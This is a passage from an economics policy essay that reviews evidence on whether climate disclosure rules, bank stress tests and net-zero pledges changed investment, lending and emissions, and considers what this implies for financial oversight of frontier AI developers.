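Mésonnier and Nguyen measured these changes in logarithms and obtained an effect of −0.496. Since e^(−0.496) is about 0.61, French institutional investors held 39% less in fossil-fuel securities than they would have without the law. These investors owned about €71 billion of these securities at the end of 2015, so Mésonnier and Nguyen estimate that the law redirected some €28 billion.

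The method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the law, as they had before 2016. The gap opened during the first year and was still about 40% in 2019. To check that they were measuring sales and not falling prices, Mésonnier and Nguyen recalculated all holdings at constant prices. They also left each large country out of the control group in turn, and collapsed the quarterly data into two periods, since repeated observations of the same holdings can make a result look more certain than it is. These checks barely changed the estimate. They could not extend the comparison much beyond 2019 because a law of November that year partly extended the duty to banks, as they mention in a later blog post.

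Some doubt remains about the cause. The Paris conference took place just before the law came into force, and campaigners may have pressed French fund managers harder than French banks for reasons unrelated to reporting, which would make the estimate too high. Many European institutions also made voluntary climate pledges during these years. If those pledges led the control group to sell too, they would make the estimate too low.

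The pattern of sales suggests that investors cared about appearances. They cut holdings of coal and unconventional fuels, such as shale gas, about twice as much as holdings of ordinary oil and gas. They also cut holdings of companies outside the euro area 3.5 times as much as those inside it. An investor worried mainly about stranded oil reserves would have little reason to favor European oil companies. Banque de France's *Climate reporting by investors and energy transition* (2021) describes selling fossil-fuel securities as a relatively quick and easy way to comply and to have something to tell the public. Reporting was apparently harder, since an official review in 2019 found that only half of the 48 largest institutions had published something on every required item.

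Every share that a French fund sold had a buyer, and the study does not identify the buyers. Some may have been funds elsewhere in the euro area. In that case, the control group's holdings rose because the French ones fell, and the comparison counts those sales twice. The cuts were also in shares rather than bonds. Selling an existing share takes no money from the company that issued it, and raises its cost of capital only if the sale lowers the share price. The €28 billion was about 0.6% of the roughly €4,900 billion in shares and bonds that these fossil-fuel companies had outstanding, so any effect on prices was probably small. Euro area financial institutions as a whole held more fossil-fuel securities in 2019 than in 2013. Mésonnier and Nguyen did not study emissions, and their results do not show that any oil company paid more for capital or produced less oil.

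### Rules on the companies that emit

Other governments have required emitters themselves to report, so researchers can check directly whether emissions fell. Since October 2013, listed companies incorporated in the United Kingdom have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The total includes emissions from the company's own operations (Scope 1) and from producing the energy it buys (Scope 2), but not those of its suppliers and customers (Scope 3).

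*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these British companies with 104 listed companies in other European countries between 2009 and 2018. All of them owned industrial sites in the European Union's carbon market, where independent verifiers check each site's direct emissions. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant effect on their profit margins.

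The direct emissions were already public before 2013, but an official register listed them by site, so anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which sites it owned. The rule required companies to publish the total in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues suggest that this acted as a "pillory", exposing companies to customers, employees and investors who dislike pollution.

The 8% estimate is fragile. It depends on 24 companies, and a 2020 draft of the paper by Downar and colleagues had put the cut at 14% to 18%. In their year-by-year results, the British companies pulled ahead in cutting emissions for about two years, then the two groups converged again. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found a larger cut of about 16%, but without the site-level verified data. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026)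 reviewed the British studies together and judged the reductions "one-off but persistent". Persistent reductions are hard to reconcile with the convergence that Downar and colleagues found.

In the United States, the effect of measuring emissions can be separated from the effect of publishing them. From 2010 the Environmental Protection Agency required more than 6,200 large sites, which produced about half of the country's emissions, to measure and report what they emitted, but it did not publish the first figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compares emissions from 2010 to 2013 at American industrial sites with those at Canadian sites, which already reported under a similar scheme. After publication, emissions at the American sites fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Measurement alone had no significant effect, but this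 finding is less secure because Tomar had to estimate emissions for the years before 2010.

### Where the emissions went

A company can lower its reported emissions by moving them to sites exempt from the disclosure rule. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied American power plants, which Tomar left out, and found that companies that owned both reporting and exempt plants shifted emissions to the exempt ones. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), emissions fell by more than 7% at reporting plants but rose by at least 25% at some small exempt plants.

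Two further studies with wider measures of emissions find weaker evidence of an overall reduction. *Under Pressure?* (Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues, 2022) counts the worldwide emissions of companies covered by the American programme. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) adds suppliers' emissions to those of British companies.

| Study | Emissions counted | Estimated effect of the rule |
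|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | Direct emissions at European sites | About 8% lower |
| Tomar | Emissions at American industrial sites | 7.9% lower |
| Yang and colleagues | Emissions at American power plants | Over 7% lower at reporting plants, higher at some exempt ones |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | Companies' worldwide emissions | Better emissions intensity, but no extra cut in the total |
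| Deng and colleagues | Companies' own emissions, bought energy and suppliers | Little change in the total |

Deng and colleagues compared 321 British companies with 522 others. The British companies' reported emissions fell, but their estimated supplier emissions rose by 4.3%, roughly offsetting the fall. Estimates of supplier emissions are unreliable because fewer than 6% of the companies published any, so Deng and colleagues also examined the suppliers' own direct emissions. These rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers and fell at their domestic ones, which the rule also covered. This is fairly persuasive evidence that some companies outsourced their pollution.

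Some evidence points against such shifting. Tan, Luo and Su, in *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, report from a study of several countries that mandates also reduced supply-chain emissions. Tomar found that the American cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, whose production is hard to move abroad. The safest reading is that disclosure rules reduced the emissions companies had to report, by less than a tenth in the better-measured studies, and that the effect on total emissions was smaller and may have been close to zero in Britain.

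### Why companies responded

Tomar attributes the American cuts to benchmarking, in which managers learn from published figures how their sites compare with similar ones. Consistent with this explanation, the sites that the figures showed to be unusually dirty cut the most. In 2012, managers could see their competitors' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. A site's relative standing in the 2010 data predicted how much it would cut, while its standing in the unpublished 2011 data did not. This result is hard to explain unless managers read the figures.

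Other tests support the same conclusion. The spread of emissions within each industry narrowed by 20% to 31%, depending on the measure. Companies that often looked up other companies' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7% more than companies that did not. Sites that had used unusual industrial processes adopted more of the processes common among their peers.

Managers can learn from benchmarking that they could do better, but they still need a reason to act. Tomar found that emissions cuts were about 5% larger in states whose senators had supported climate laws, which suggests that companies hoped to avoid regulation. These states differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the timing test. It still fits the theory that expected laws matter more than expected disasters. Here, though, companies seem to have responded to the prospect of a law without waiting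 for investors to charge them for it.

Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors. The shares of high-emitting and low-emitting companies performed similarly around the date of publication. When the EPA proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about the largest source of emissions, and none came from the investing community. Yang and colleagues, however, found larger cuts at power plants with publicly traded owners and concluded that public or shareholder pressure was a primary cause. Tomar found larger cuts at sites whose owners were not publicly traded. Both could be right, since they studied different industries. In an article for Columbia Law School's blog, Tomar (2023) accepts that a rule from the securities regulator could work through investor scrutiny instead.

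In Britain, as Witney explains, institutional investors reduced their holdings of high emitters after 2013, but nobody has shown that this caused the emission cuts. Witney also cites evidence that companies do not closely track their cost of capital or respond to relatively small changes in it. If so, a developer might not notice a surcharge of 10 basis points.

Some British companies in energy-intensive industries cut emissions because they saw a chance to save money, and others had never measured their emissions until the rule required it. Cutting emissions can lower a factory's fuel bill, but an AI developer usually loses money by delaying a dangerous model.

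### Whether AI safety has an equivalent of the tonne

Most of this evidence depends on emissions being easy to compare. Downar and colleagues point out that improvements in other areas of corporate responsibility are often hard to establish because there is no accepted way to measure them. Greenhouse gases are an exception because companies can measure them physically, outsiders can verify the figures, and agreed weights convert every gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a cement works or a power station.

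Two recent studies suggest that consistent reporting helps reduce emissions. *The Real Effect of Harmonizing Climate Disclosures*, an ECGI article by the accounting professor Aaron Yoon, describes what happened after CDP, a voluntary reporting platform, reorganised its questionnaire around the TCFD's four headings in 2018. Yoon and two co-authors followed more than 14,000 companies in 91 countries. Those that used the new format had direct emissions 5.9% lower than their peers after one year and 7.7% lower after three. Companies chose whether to take part, so the ones that did may already have been planning to cut emissions. *Stock Exchange ESG Disclosure Guidance and Corporate Carbon Mitigation* (2026) links guidance from stock exchanges to lower direct emissions, but finds a weaker effect where companies followed several frameworks at once.

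The companies on CDP's platform already had greenhouse gas emissions, measured in tonnes, to report. Drafts for AI disclosure that borrow the TCFD's headings would copy the format without supplying an equivalent quantity for AI, and the obvious candidates each have a serious defect.

The computing power used to train a model can be measured and compared across models, but it indicates a model's scale rather than its danger. Two models trained with the same amount of computing could have very different safeguards, and a developer with a more efficient training method could report a lower figure for an equally dangerous model.

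Accident counts measure harm directly and may work for frequent, minor failures, but they reveal very little about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.05% chance. Over ten years, the first has a 95% chance of causing no catastrophe and the second a 99.5% chance, so both would probably have a count of zero.

Safety tests come closer, because they can reveal a danger before it causes harm. A tester might report how often a model helps with a simulated cyberattack or disobeys an instruction to stop. But the result depends on how hard the tester tries to provoke the behaviour, and a developer could train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations. There is also no agreed way to combine the results. If one model does worse on cyberattack tests and another on biological weapons tests,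 investors have no equivalent of the carbon weights for judging which developer is riskier.

Mining offers a more promising precedent. Downar and colleagues recount that an American law required mining companies to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, and that worker safety improved even though the records were already public. Citations are easy to count because an inspector has already compared the mine with a legal standard. AI developers could publish similar records if a government set standards and sent inspectors, but disclosure would then supplement direct regulation.

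Investors can sometimes act without a precise unit of measurement. French investors chose their own methods and still sold fossil-fuel securities, because coal companies were easy to recognise. Frontier AI developers are just as easy to recognise, but selling shares in all of them would not reward the safer ones. Investors would need a credible safety ranking to do that.

Peer comparison also works differently with only a handful of frontier developers. It might embarrass the most careless developer into catching up, which would be valuable if that company accounted for most of the danger. If all of them were taking similar risks, each would learn only that its own risk-taking was typical. Detailed disclosure could even increase the danger by helping competitors copy one another's methods. Tomar cites a study finding that American fracking companies, after a disclosure rule, changed their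 chemical mixtures to resemble those of more productive rivals.

An effect as small as the one on emissions could still be worthwhile. For the $1 trillion developer in the earlier example, an 8% reduction in the chance of catastrophe would be worth $4 billion a year to society. To achieve it, a rule would have to cover models that developers use internally as well as those they release, and work done by contractors as well as employees. Otherwise a developer could move dangerous work to where it did not have to report it, as some power companies did with their emissions.

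## Loan data on climate stress tests and bank pledges

Bank loans are better documented than share trades, where researchers often cannot tell who bought what. Since September 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) has kept a monthly register of euro-area company loans called AnaCredit, which records each loan's lender, borrower, amount, interest rate and repayment date. Economists have used these and similar records to examine whether banks that had to study climate risk then lent less to polluters or charged them more. Their studies test the second and third links of the chain in cases where the pressure comes from a supervisor rather than a disclosure rule.

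### What supervisors asked of the banks

The ECB's 2022 climate stress test covered only the large euro-area banks that it supervises directly, while national authorities supervise most of the smaller ones. The tested banks answered a questionnaire about how they measured climate risk, and reported their exposure to high-emitting industries and the emissions of the companies they financed. Forty-one of them also estimated their losses under common scenarios. The ECB found that about 60% of the banks had no framework for climate stress testing and that only 20% considered climate risk when granting loans. Yet almost two-thirds of the banks' income from corporate customers came from high-emitting industries.

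The exercise had much weaker consequences than an ordinary stress test. De Bandt, Nefzi and Werner (2026) explain in *Stress Testing European Banks’ Transition Risk and Lending Behavior* that projected losses did not automatically raise any bank's capital requirement. The ECB also published totals for the banking sector rather than results for each bank. Its one available threat was periodic penalty payments, which it had indicated it might impose on banks that persistently fell short of its expectations on climate risk. It has since imposed them on one bank.

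Banks responded at least by changing how they described and organised their work. *The impact of ECB Banking Supervision on climate risk and sustainable finance* (Beyer and Schreiner, 2024) compares large banks with smaller ones after 2020, when the ECB began to supervise climate risk. It finds that the large banks improved their management of this risk and provided more green finance. FinTech Global's *ECB researchers claim that EU banks have already reduced climate risk* reports that the results cover 113 large banks and that the researchers acknowledge problems with data quality, including possible greenwashing. This limitation is serious here because a bank can improve its reported risk management without changing any of its loans.

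*Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2025) measured disclosure more directly, by counting how many of 35 climate items each of 230 listed European banks disclosed in its public reports. British, French or European authorities had run climate stress tests on 55 of these banks. The average tested bank added about 12 items, twice as many as the average untested bank. But about half of the tested banks accounted for the whole difference, and the rest disclosed no more than the untested banks.

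### How much the banks lent

Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco (2025), in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests*, used AnaCredit to compare banks that took the ECB's 2022 climate stress test with banks that did not. After the test, the participants significantly reduced credit to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, and the cuts affected smaller borrowers more than larger ones. Only the banks that performed best in the test made significant cuts.

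Gschossmann and colleagues conclude that banks with better climate risk management are more ready to act on what they know. This is plausible, but the stress test graded banks on preparations they had already made, so the best performers may have been the banks most likely to reduce lending to polluters anyway.

Aiello, an economist at the Bank of Italy, found that large banks under ECB supervision reduced credit to high-emitting companies by about 2.5% relative to smaller banks. Banks that had already set targets for reducing emissions cut credit by 3.6%. Those without targets cut it by about 1%, which is too little to distinguish from no change. On these figures, a polluter that owed €100 million to an average supervised bank would have had to find €2.5 million elsewhere, which would give it little reason to redesign a factory. Aiello found no general difference in what the banks charged.

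Bischof and colleagues followed 66,669 borrowers, nearly all of them private companies, and found no average effect on lending. They then compared tested banks that had greatly expanded their climate disclosures with other tested banks. The more open banks reduced their long-term lending to the third of borrowers with the highest emissions for their size. These borrowers then grew more slowly than similar customers of other banks and invested less in buildings and equipment. The tested banks that had disclosed little increased their long-term lending.

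This is evidence that bank credit can affect what a company builds. It also suggests some polluters moved to a less demanding lender, even though supervisors had tested that lender too. The estimates are rough because Bischof and colleagues had to infer loans from borrowers' accounts and could not track when companies changed banks.

In all these studies, the banks that changed their lending already had some reason to do so. They were better prepared, had set their own targets, or had investors who asked about the climate. The test seems mostly to have strengthened an existing inclination.

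### What the banks charged

De Bandt and colleagues looked for a change in price. Their main sample contains 2,214,833 new loans, made in the two years on either side of October 2021, when the ECB sent banks the detailed method for its test. For each group of banks, they estimated the relationship

spread = a + b × ln(carbon intensity).

The spread is the part of the interest rate above a benchmark, in percentage points. Carbon intensity is the borrower's emissions divided by its turnover, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope b measures how much more a dirtier borrower pays. For example, a slope of 0.07 means a borrower with 2.7 times the carbon intensity of another pays 7 basis points more. The estimated effect of the stress test is the change in b at tested banks minus the change in b at untested banks, a difference-in-differences.

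Before the test, tested and untested banks both charged carbon-intensive borrowers more, with a slope of about 0.07. Afterwards, the slope at tested banks rose on average by only 0.004 relative to untested banks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.06, so the test could have nearly doubled the existing premium or removed most of it. De Bandt and colleagues have stronger evidence that banks did not reprice loans to customers they kept, because that estimate is almost exactly zero, with a margin of about 0.02 either way.

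They also divide the average into four parts:

0.004 = 0.000 − 0.090 + 0.098 − 0.004.

From left to right, the parts on the right-hand side are:

- a change in price for the same customer of the same bank;
- a shift in new lending among continuing customers;
- a difference in how banks priced loans to customers who arrived or left;
- a change in the kind of customers who arrived or left.

On this account, the average is near zero because two large responses cancel out. Tested banks moved new loans towards their cleaner existing customers, which left fewer dirty borrowers paying a high rate. They also priced loans to incoming and departing customers more strictly. The study's best-known figure, that carbon-intensive new borrowers paid about 10 basis points more, comes from this stricter pricing.

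Loan counts appear to confirm the shift towards cleaner customers. De Bandt and colleagues sorted borrowers into ten groups by carbon intensity and estimate that the dirtiest group's share of new loans at tested banks fell from 9.0% to 2.5%, while the cleanest group's share rose from 9.9% to 12.4%.

That fall is probably too large to be the effect of the test alone. The equation used to estimate it lets the mix of borrowers change only at tested banks after the test, so a change that happened at every bank can be counted as an effect of the test. Inflation could have contributed to such a change, because rapid price rises in 2022 raised companies' turnover and so lowered their emissions per euro of turnover, even if they polluted as much as before.

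French banks had taken part in an earlier pilot, so October 2021 was not their first exposure to a climate stress test. When de Bandt and colleagues allow for this, the shift among continuing customers disappears. The stricter pricing of incoming and departing customers remains, but falls from 0.098 to 0.026 percentage points. They warn that this version is also imperfect because it treats a bank that took both tests like a bank that took one. The evidence still supports a small premium for new customers better than it supports a general retreat from polluters.

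All these estimates depend on a rough measure of pollution. Most small companies publish no emissions, so de Bandt and colleagues start from the total for each industry in each country, divide it among companies of different sizes, and adjust for each borrower's turnover. If two similar steelmakers had the same turnover but one had installed a cleaner furnace, the method would give them the same carbon intensity. The study therefore could not detect whether a bank rewarded the cleaner one, and a scheme for AI developers would need to produce that kind of reward.

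### The French pilot, where polluters received more credit

The French supervisor ran its pilot between July 2020 and April 2021. Nine banking groups, which held 85% of the assets of the French banking system, estimated how three paths for carbon prices up to 2050 would affect their borrowers in 55 industries. Each group also discussed the results with the supervisor individually. Participation was officially voluntary, though people in the policy community described it as effectively compulsory. No bank could fail the test, and none faced a higher capital requirement.

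In *Climate stress tests, bank lending, and the transition to the carbon-neutral economy*, Fuchs, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied 1,673 large loans to French companies between 2015 and 2023. These were syndicated loans, which several banks make together, and they averaged $600 million. Fuchs and colleagues compared the nine groups in the pilot with other French banks and with foreign banks that lent to French companies. After the pilot, the participating banks increased their lending to high emitters by 38% relative to their lending to low emitters and to the behaviour of the other banks. They also charged high emitters about 16 basis points more, or $960,000 a year on an average loan.

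This looks like the opposite of what Gschossmann and colleagues found. Fuchs and colleagues attribute it to what the banks learned. A bank may prefer to avoid a company when it knows only that the company pollutes, but may be willing to finance the company's plans at a higher rate after examining them. Several results fit this explanation. The extra lending was in loans of more than three years, and participating banks became roughly 8 to 9 percentage points more likely to give high emitters a loan with a green purpose or environmental conditions. In calls with investors and analysts, participating banks also talked more about emissions and about discussing climate risk with borrowers.

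Another possible explanation is that borrowers wanted more money. A more cautious lender would normally raise the price and lend less, so a rise in both price and amount usually suggests higher demand. Fuchs and colleagues reduce this concern by comparing companies in the same industry in the same year, and by repeating the analysis without 2022 and 2023, when the war in Ukraine disrupted energy markets. But the participating banks may still have served the companies whose need for credit grew most.

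Fuchs and colleagues also found that high emitters that received a loan from a participating bank became 49 percentage points more likely to set an emissions reduction target and 23 points more likely to have an emissions policy. The renewable share of their energy was 15 points higher. But there was no convincing evidence that their total or direct emissions fell, and the companies did not drop suppliers with poor environmental records.

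The data end in 2023, by which time the companies had changed their policies much more than their emissions. Emissions could still fall later, because a company may need many years to replace a furnace or a fleet of vehicles. An AI developer under pressure from a lender could likewise improve only its written policies.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they examined different borrowers and different outcomes.

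| Study | Loans studied | Comparison group | Result for high emitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gschossmann and colleagues | Euro area loans around the 2022 ECB test | Banks that did not take part | Less credit, mainly from the best-performing banks |
| Aiello | Euro area loans under ECB climate supervision | Smaller banks | About 2.5% less credit, no general change in price |
| Bischof and colleagues | 66,669 mostly private borrowers, 2017 to 2022 | Untested banks, then less open tested banks | No average effect, less long-term credit from the more open banks |
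| De Bandt and colleagues | 2.2 million new loans around the 2022 ECB test | Smaller banks | No clear average change in price, a premium of 3 to 10 basis points for new customers |
| Fuchs and colleagues | 1,673 syndicated loans, 2015 to 2023 | Other French and foreign banks | 38% more credit, at about 16 basis points more |

The borrowers in the French study were large companies, many with published emissions and staff who could write a transition plan. A bank can afford to investigate a $600 million loan. It is less likely to investigate a small metalworking firm, and may instead lend less to the whole industry. That would explain why small borrowers lost most in the study by Gschossmann and colleagues, while large ones gained in the French study.

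The studies also define polluters differently. Gschossmann and colleagues identify polluting industries, Fuchs and colleagues use companies' own emissions, and de Bandt and colleagues use estimates. A bank that lent less to the steel industry but more to the steelmaker with the best climate plan would appear to abandon polluters in some studies and support them in others. Studies of the total credit a company owes also miss much of what happens to the price of new loans, while studies of prices miss the borrowers whom banks turned away.

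The price effects are nevertheless all modest. De Bandt and colleagues cite an earlier review of ten studies of how banks respond to climate transition risk, with or without a stress test. Most of the studies found that loan spreads rose by 25 to 50 basis points. Expected climate policy therefore seems to have affected loan prices more than the stress tests did, which fits the theory that finance mainly passes on the effect of laws made elsewhere.

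### Pledges without a supervisor

Many of the same banks had also promised to act on their own. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which has since closed, began in 2021 with United Nations backing. Its members committed to aligning their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. They had to set targets for particular industries, such as power generation or oil and gas, have a third party check those targets, and report their progress. The alliance was among the strictest voluntary climate schemes for banks.

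Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, tested whether members kept their pledges. Of the 331 banking groups in their data, 34 had joined, and those 34 accounted for more than 60% of bank lending in Europe. Like Mésonnier and Nguyen, they combined two comparisons, one between each bank's lending to the industries it had targeted and its other lending, and one between banks that had pledged and banks that had not.

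The loan data show no sign that the pledging banks withdrew from the industries they had targeted. The estimates rule out a cut in lending of more than 2.6%, or of more than 4% for mining, which includes coal, oil and gas. The result also held in comparisons of loans from pledging and other banks to the same company in the same year, so it does not depend on which companies wanted credit. Interest rates did not change either, and the pledging banks did not increase their financing of renewable power projects faster than other banks did.

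Some of these banks said they preferred to keep lending to polluters and persuade them to change. But Sastry and colleagues found that companies that depended on pledging banks were no more likely than other companies to set an approved emissions target, and their independently verified emissions did not fall by more.

The pledges did benefit the banks. After joining, a bank's overall ESG rating rose by more than half a notch on average (a full notch separates AA from AAA), and its environmental score rose by 0.77 on a scale that goes up to 10. The rating agency evidently rewarded the promise, or the reporting that came with it, before any change in lending. Proposals to set an AI developer's cost of capital by an index of its safety practices could have the same problem. If the index gives credit for signing a commitment, a developer could get cheaper capital without changing its practices.

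The evidence supports some contrast between supervision and pledges, but not the conclusion that supervision works and pledges do not. Aiello found an average cut of 2.5% under supervision, and Sastry and colleagues could just have missed an effect of that size. The banks that pledged were also mostly very large, with average assets of about €446 billion, compared with about €30 billion for the rest. They joined from 2021 onwards, around the time the ECB was preparing its test for the large banks. If that test had caused a big retreat from polluting industries, part of the retreat should have appeared in the comparison by Sastry and colleagues as an apparent effect of the pledges, but they found no such effect.

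Supervision and pledges may also work best together. Aiello found the largest cuts at supervised banks that had set their own targets, and in the French study only banks that had already signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Banking responded clearly to the pilot. Supervisors can ask a bank about its pledge, which gives the bank a reason to keep it. Neither study can prove that the combination works better, because banks that make pledges differ from other banks in many ways.

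### What scrutiny can do without capital charges

A stress test can change lending without a capital charge in two ways. One is by giving the bank information it had not bothered to collect. De Bandt and colleagues set out a model of this, which one can reduce to a single line. If a competitive bank has no other costs and loses everything when a borrower defaults, it breaks even when

p × (1 + r) = 1,

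where p is the chance of repayment and r is the interest rate. At a 99% chance of repayment, the bank must charge about 1.01%. If the test reveals that a carbon tax would lower the chance to 98.9%, it must charge about 1.11%. A discovery of one extra default in a thousand therefore adds 10 basis points.

The model also explains why a bank might refuse a loan instead of raising the rate. A higher rate can drive away careful borrowers or push those who remain into riskier projects, so that p falls as r rises. Beyond some point, charging more loses the bank money, so the bank turns away borrowers even if they would pay a higher rate.

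The other way is through scrutiny. Managers who know that a supervisor will ask about their most polluting customers have a reason to prepare an answer, and may expect a capital charge or a penalty later. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of information. De Bandt and colleagues found that the 41 banks which had to model their losses in detail changed their lending no more than large banks that had completed only the simpler parts of the test. That suggests taking part mattered more than the extra modelling, although the ECB had not chosen the 41 at random. The results from Gschossmann and colleagues fit the information explanation less well than they first appear to, because only the best prepared banks made significant cuts, even though the least prepared had the most to learn.

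Both routes lead a bank to protect itself. A supervisor who asked banks to study their loans to AI developers would make them think about licensing laws, lawsuits, security failures and falling revenue. The banks might well find dangers they had overlooked. They might also decide to lend more to a risky developer at a slightly higher price, as the French banks apparently did with large polluters.

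Capital charges would give supervisors a stronger tool, but they may not solve this problem either. De Bandt and colleagues describe a study of Brazil, where banks had to hold capital against environmental risk. Large banks cut credit to the affected industries, smaller banks replaced part of it, and neither output nor emissions changed significantly. Fuchs and colleagues cite theoretical work which finds that capital requirements can protect banks from the risks of a carbon transition, but that they reduce emissions less effectively than a carbon tax and that a charge on dirty loans may even crowd out clean ones.

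### How much developers depend on banks

Most of the companies in these studies had few alternatives to borrowing from a bank. In Bischof and colleagues' sample, 98.9% had no shares or bonds listed on a regulated exchange. Even so, some companies seem to have escaped the pressure by finding another lender.

Frontier AI developers can do without bank loans much more easily. Google and Meta can fund AI from the profits of their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised most of their money by selling shares, including to large technology companies. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. These investors also supply computing power and sell the resulting models to their own customers, which gives them commercial reasons that banks lack to keep funding the developers.

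Suppose a developer has raised $100 billion, a tenth of it from banks. If a stress test led those banks to raise the interest rate by 16 basis points, as in France, the developer would pay an extra $16 million a year. If the banks instead cut their lending to it by 2.5%, the developer would have to replace $250 million, or 0.25% of its funding. Neither would be enough to make the developer take the $1 billion precaution in the earlier example.

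Banks have more influence over the companies that borrow to build data centres for AI. An AI developer could face a real delay if no bank would finance a data centre it needs. But the bank would mainly consider whether the developer can pay the rent for the length of the loan, and would ask about the safety of its models only if an accident or a new law might stop the payments.

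## Asset prices: did investors charge polluters more?

Frontier developers depend more on shareholders than on banks, so share prices are a closer test of the pricing link. Economists disagree about whether investors in polluting companies earn a "carbon premium", an extra return for bearing the risk of future climate policy. Other researchers study how companies respond when capital becomes more expensive for them.

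### What a share return can reveal

Shareholders charge a company more for capital by paying less for its shares. Suppose investors expect a share to pay $8 a year indefinitely. If they want a return of 8%, they will pay $100 for it. If they decide the company is riskier and want 9%, they will pay about $89, and the company must sell more shares to raise the same sum.

Researchers can't observe the return that investors require, so most use the return investors actually received. The two can differ widely. Unexpectedly good profits can push returns above what investors required. A rise in the required return has the opposite effect at first. If a $100 share pays a constant $8 a year and investors raise the return they require from 8% to 9%, the price falls by about $11, so a shareholder who collects the dividend still loses about 3% that year. A new premium therefore lowers returns at first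 and raises them only later.

### The carbon premium and its critics

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2019), in *Do Investors Care about Carbon Risk?*, studied companies listed in the United States between 2005 and 2017. They estimated how monthly returns varied with emissions, holding constant company size, industry, recent performance and other traits that predict returns. Companies with direct emissions one standard deviation higher had returns 1.8 percentage points a year higher on average. The difference was 2.9 points for emissions from purchased energy and 4.0 points for suppliers' emissions.

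The study measures emissions in logarithms, so a difference of one standard deviation is very large. In a similar American sample, a company one standard deviation above another emits about twenty times as much.

The premium could reflect fear of regulation. When Bolton and Kacperczyk projected the same pattern of emissions back to the 1990s, when few investors thought about carbon, they found no premium. They later studied 14,400 companies in 77 countries and found, in *Global Pricing of Carbon-Transition Risk* (2022), that the premium for total emissions was higher where domestic climate policy was stricter. But the American study found no premium for emissions intensity (emissions per dollar of sales). Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest that regulators are more likely to target the largest emitters, however efficient they are.

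Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Are Carbon Emissions Associated with Stock Returns?*, think intensity is the better measure of a company's risk, because a company could halve its total emissions by splitting in two, without polluting any less. Growth also distorts the total. If a company's sales rise by 10% while its emissions per unit fall by 2%, its total emissions rise by 7.8%. Its shares may do well because of the extra sales, and a researcher could mistake that for a reward for carbon risk.

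Their objection to the data is more damaging. Many companies don't publish their emissions, so the data firm Trucost estimates more than 70% of the American figures, apparently relying heavily on each company's size and industry. Aswani and colleagues separated the companies with estimated emissions from those that disclosed their own. The table shows the extra monthly return, in percentage points, for a company with 2.7 times the emissions of another.

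| Emissions counted | All companies | Companies that disclosed | Companies whose figures Trucost estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.060 | −0.022 (not significant) | 0.135 |
| Bought energy | 0.120 | 0.028 (not significant) | 0.204 |
| Supply chain | 0.262 | 0.223 | 0.300 |

The premium for direct emissions and purchased energy comes entirely from the estimated figures. The premium for supply-chain emissions remains when those figures are excluded, but companies have to estimate much of their supply-chain emissions themselves. If investors were rewarding cleaner factories, the effect should be clearest where the factories' actual emissions are known.

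Bolton and Kacperczyk reply that disclosure reduces uncertainty, so companies that disclose should carry a smaller premium. They also report a premium among those companies. Aswani and colleagues tried eight combinations of industry classification and definition of disclosure, and found that premium only with the combination that matched Bolton and Kacperczyk's choices. In a rejoinder, Aswani and colleagues also question the evidence that the premium grew after the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Trucost added many companies to its data at about that time, nearly all with estimated figures. Bolton and Kacperczyk's own appendix shows that the premium in the two years after Paris becomes insignificant when those companies are excluded.

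### Timing and surprises

*Carbon Returns across the Globe* (Zhang 2024) found that American companies' emissions figures typically reached investors ten months after the end of the financial year. Since emissions rise with sales, a study that matches a year's emissions with the same year's returns uses good news about sales that investors did not yet have. When Zhang used only the figures available at the time, American companies with high emissions intensity returned 0.39 percentage points a month less than those with low intensity between 2009 and 2021. Worldwide, there was no significant difference.

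These results do not prove that investors ignored carbon. Zhang attributes the low returns in developed countries partly to growing concern about the climate, which would push prices down, as in the fall from $100 to $89. After allowing for such shocks, she found that polluters had higher returns in countries with tighter climate policy. She concludes that investors have only begun to price carbon risk.

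Atilgan, Demirtas and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Carbon Premium Reflect Risk or Outperformance?*, accept that some measures show a premium and examine when in the year it arrives. If the premium were compensation for a steady risk, it should build up gradually. They found that 30% to 50% of it arrived in the three-day periods around quarterly profit announcements, which make up about 5% of trading days. High emitters kept reporting better profits than analysts had forecast.

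Atilgan and colleagues attribute much of the premium to unexpected profits, an explanation Bolton and Kacperczyk had ruled out. They suggest that some companies saved money by not cutting their emissions, and that investors failed to foresee how much this would raise profits. If so, that part of the premium was a windfall from leaving others to bear the harm, and polluters' cost of capital rose by less than the full premium.

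Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2025), in *Understanding the Pricing of Carbon Emissions*, found that there was still "no consensus" and tried to reconcile the results. In their model, if investors price emissions intensity, then

excess return = γ × e₀ − γ × D × (e₁ − e₀),

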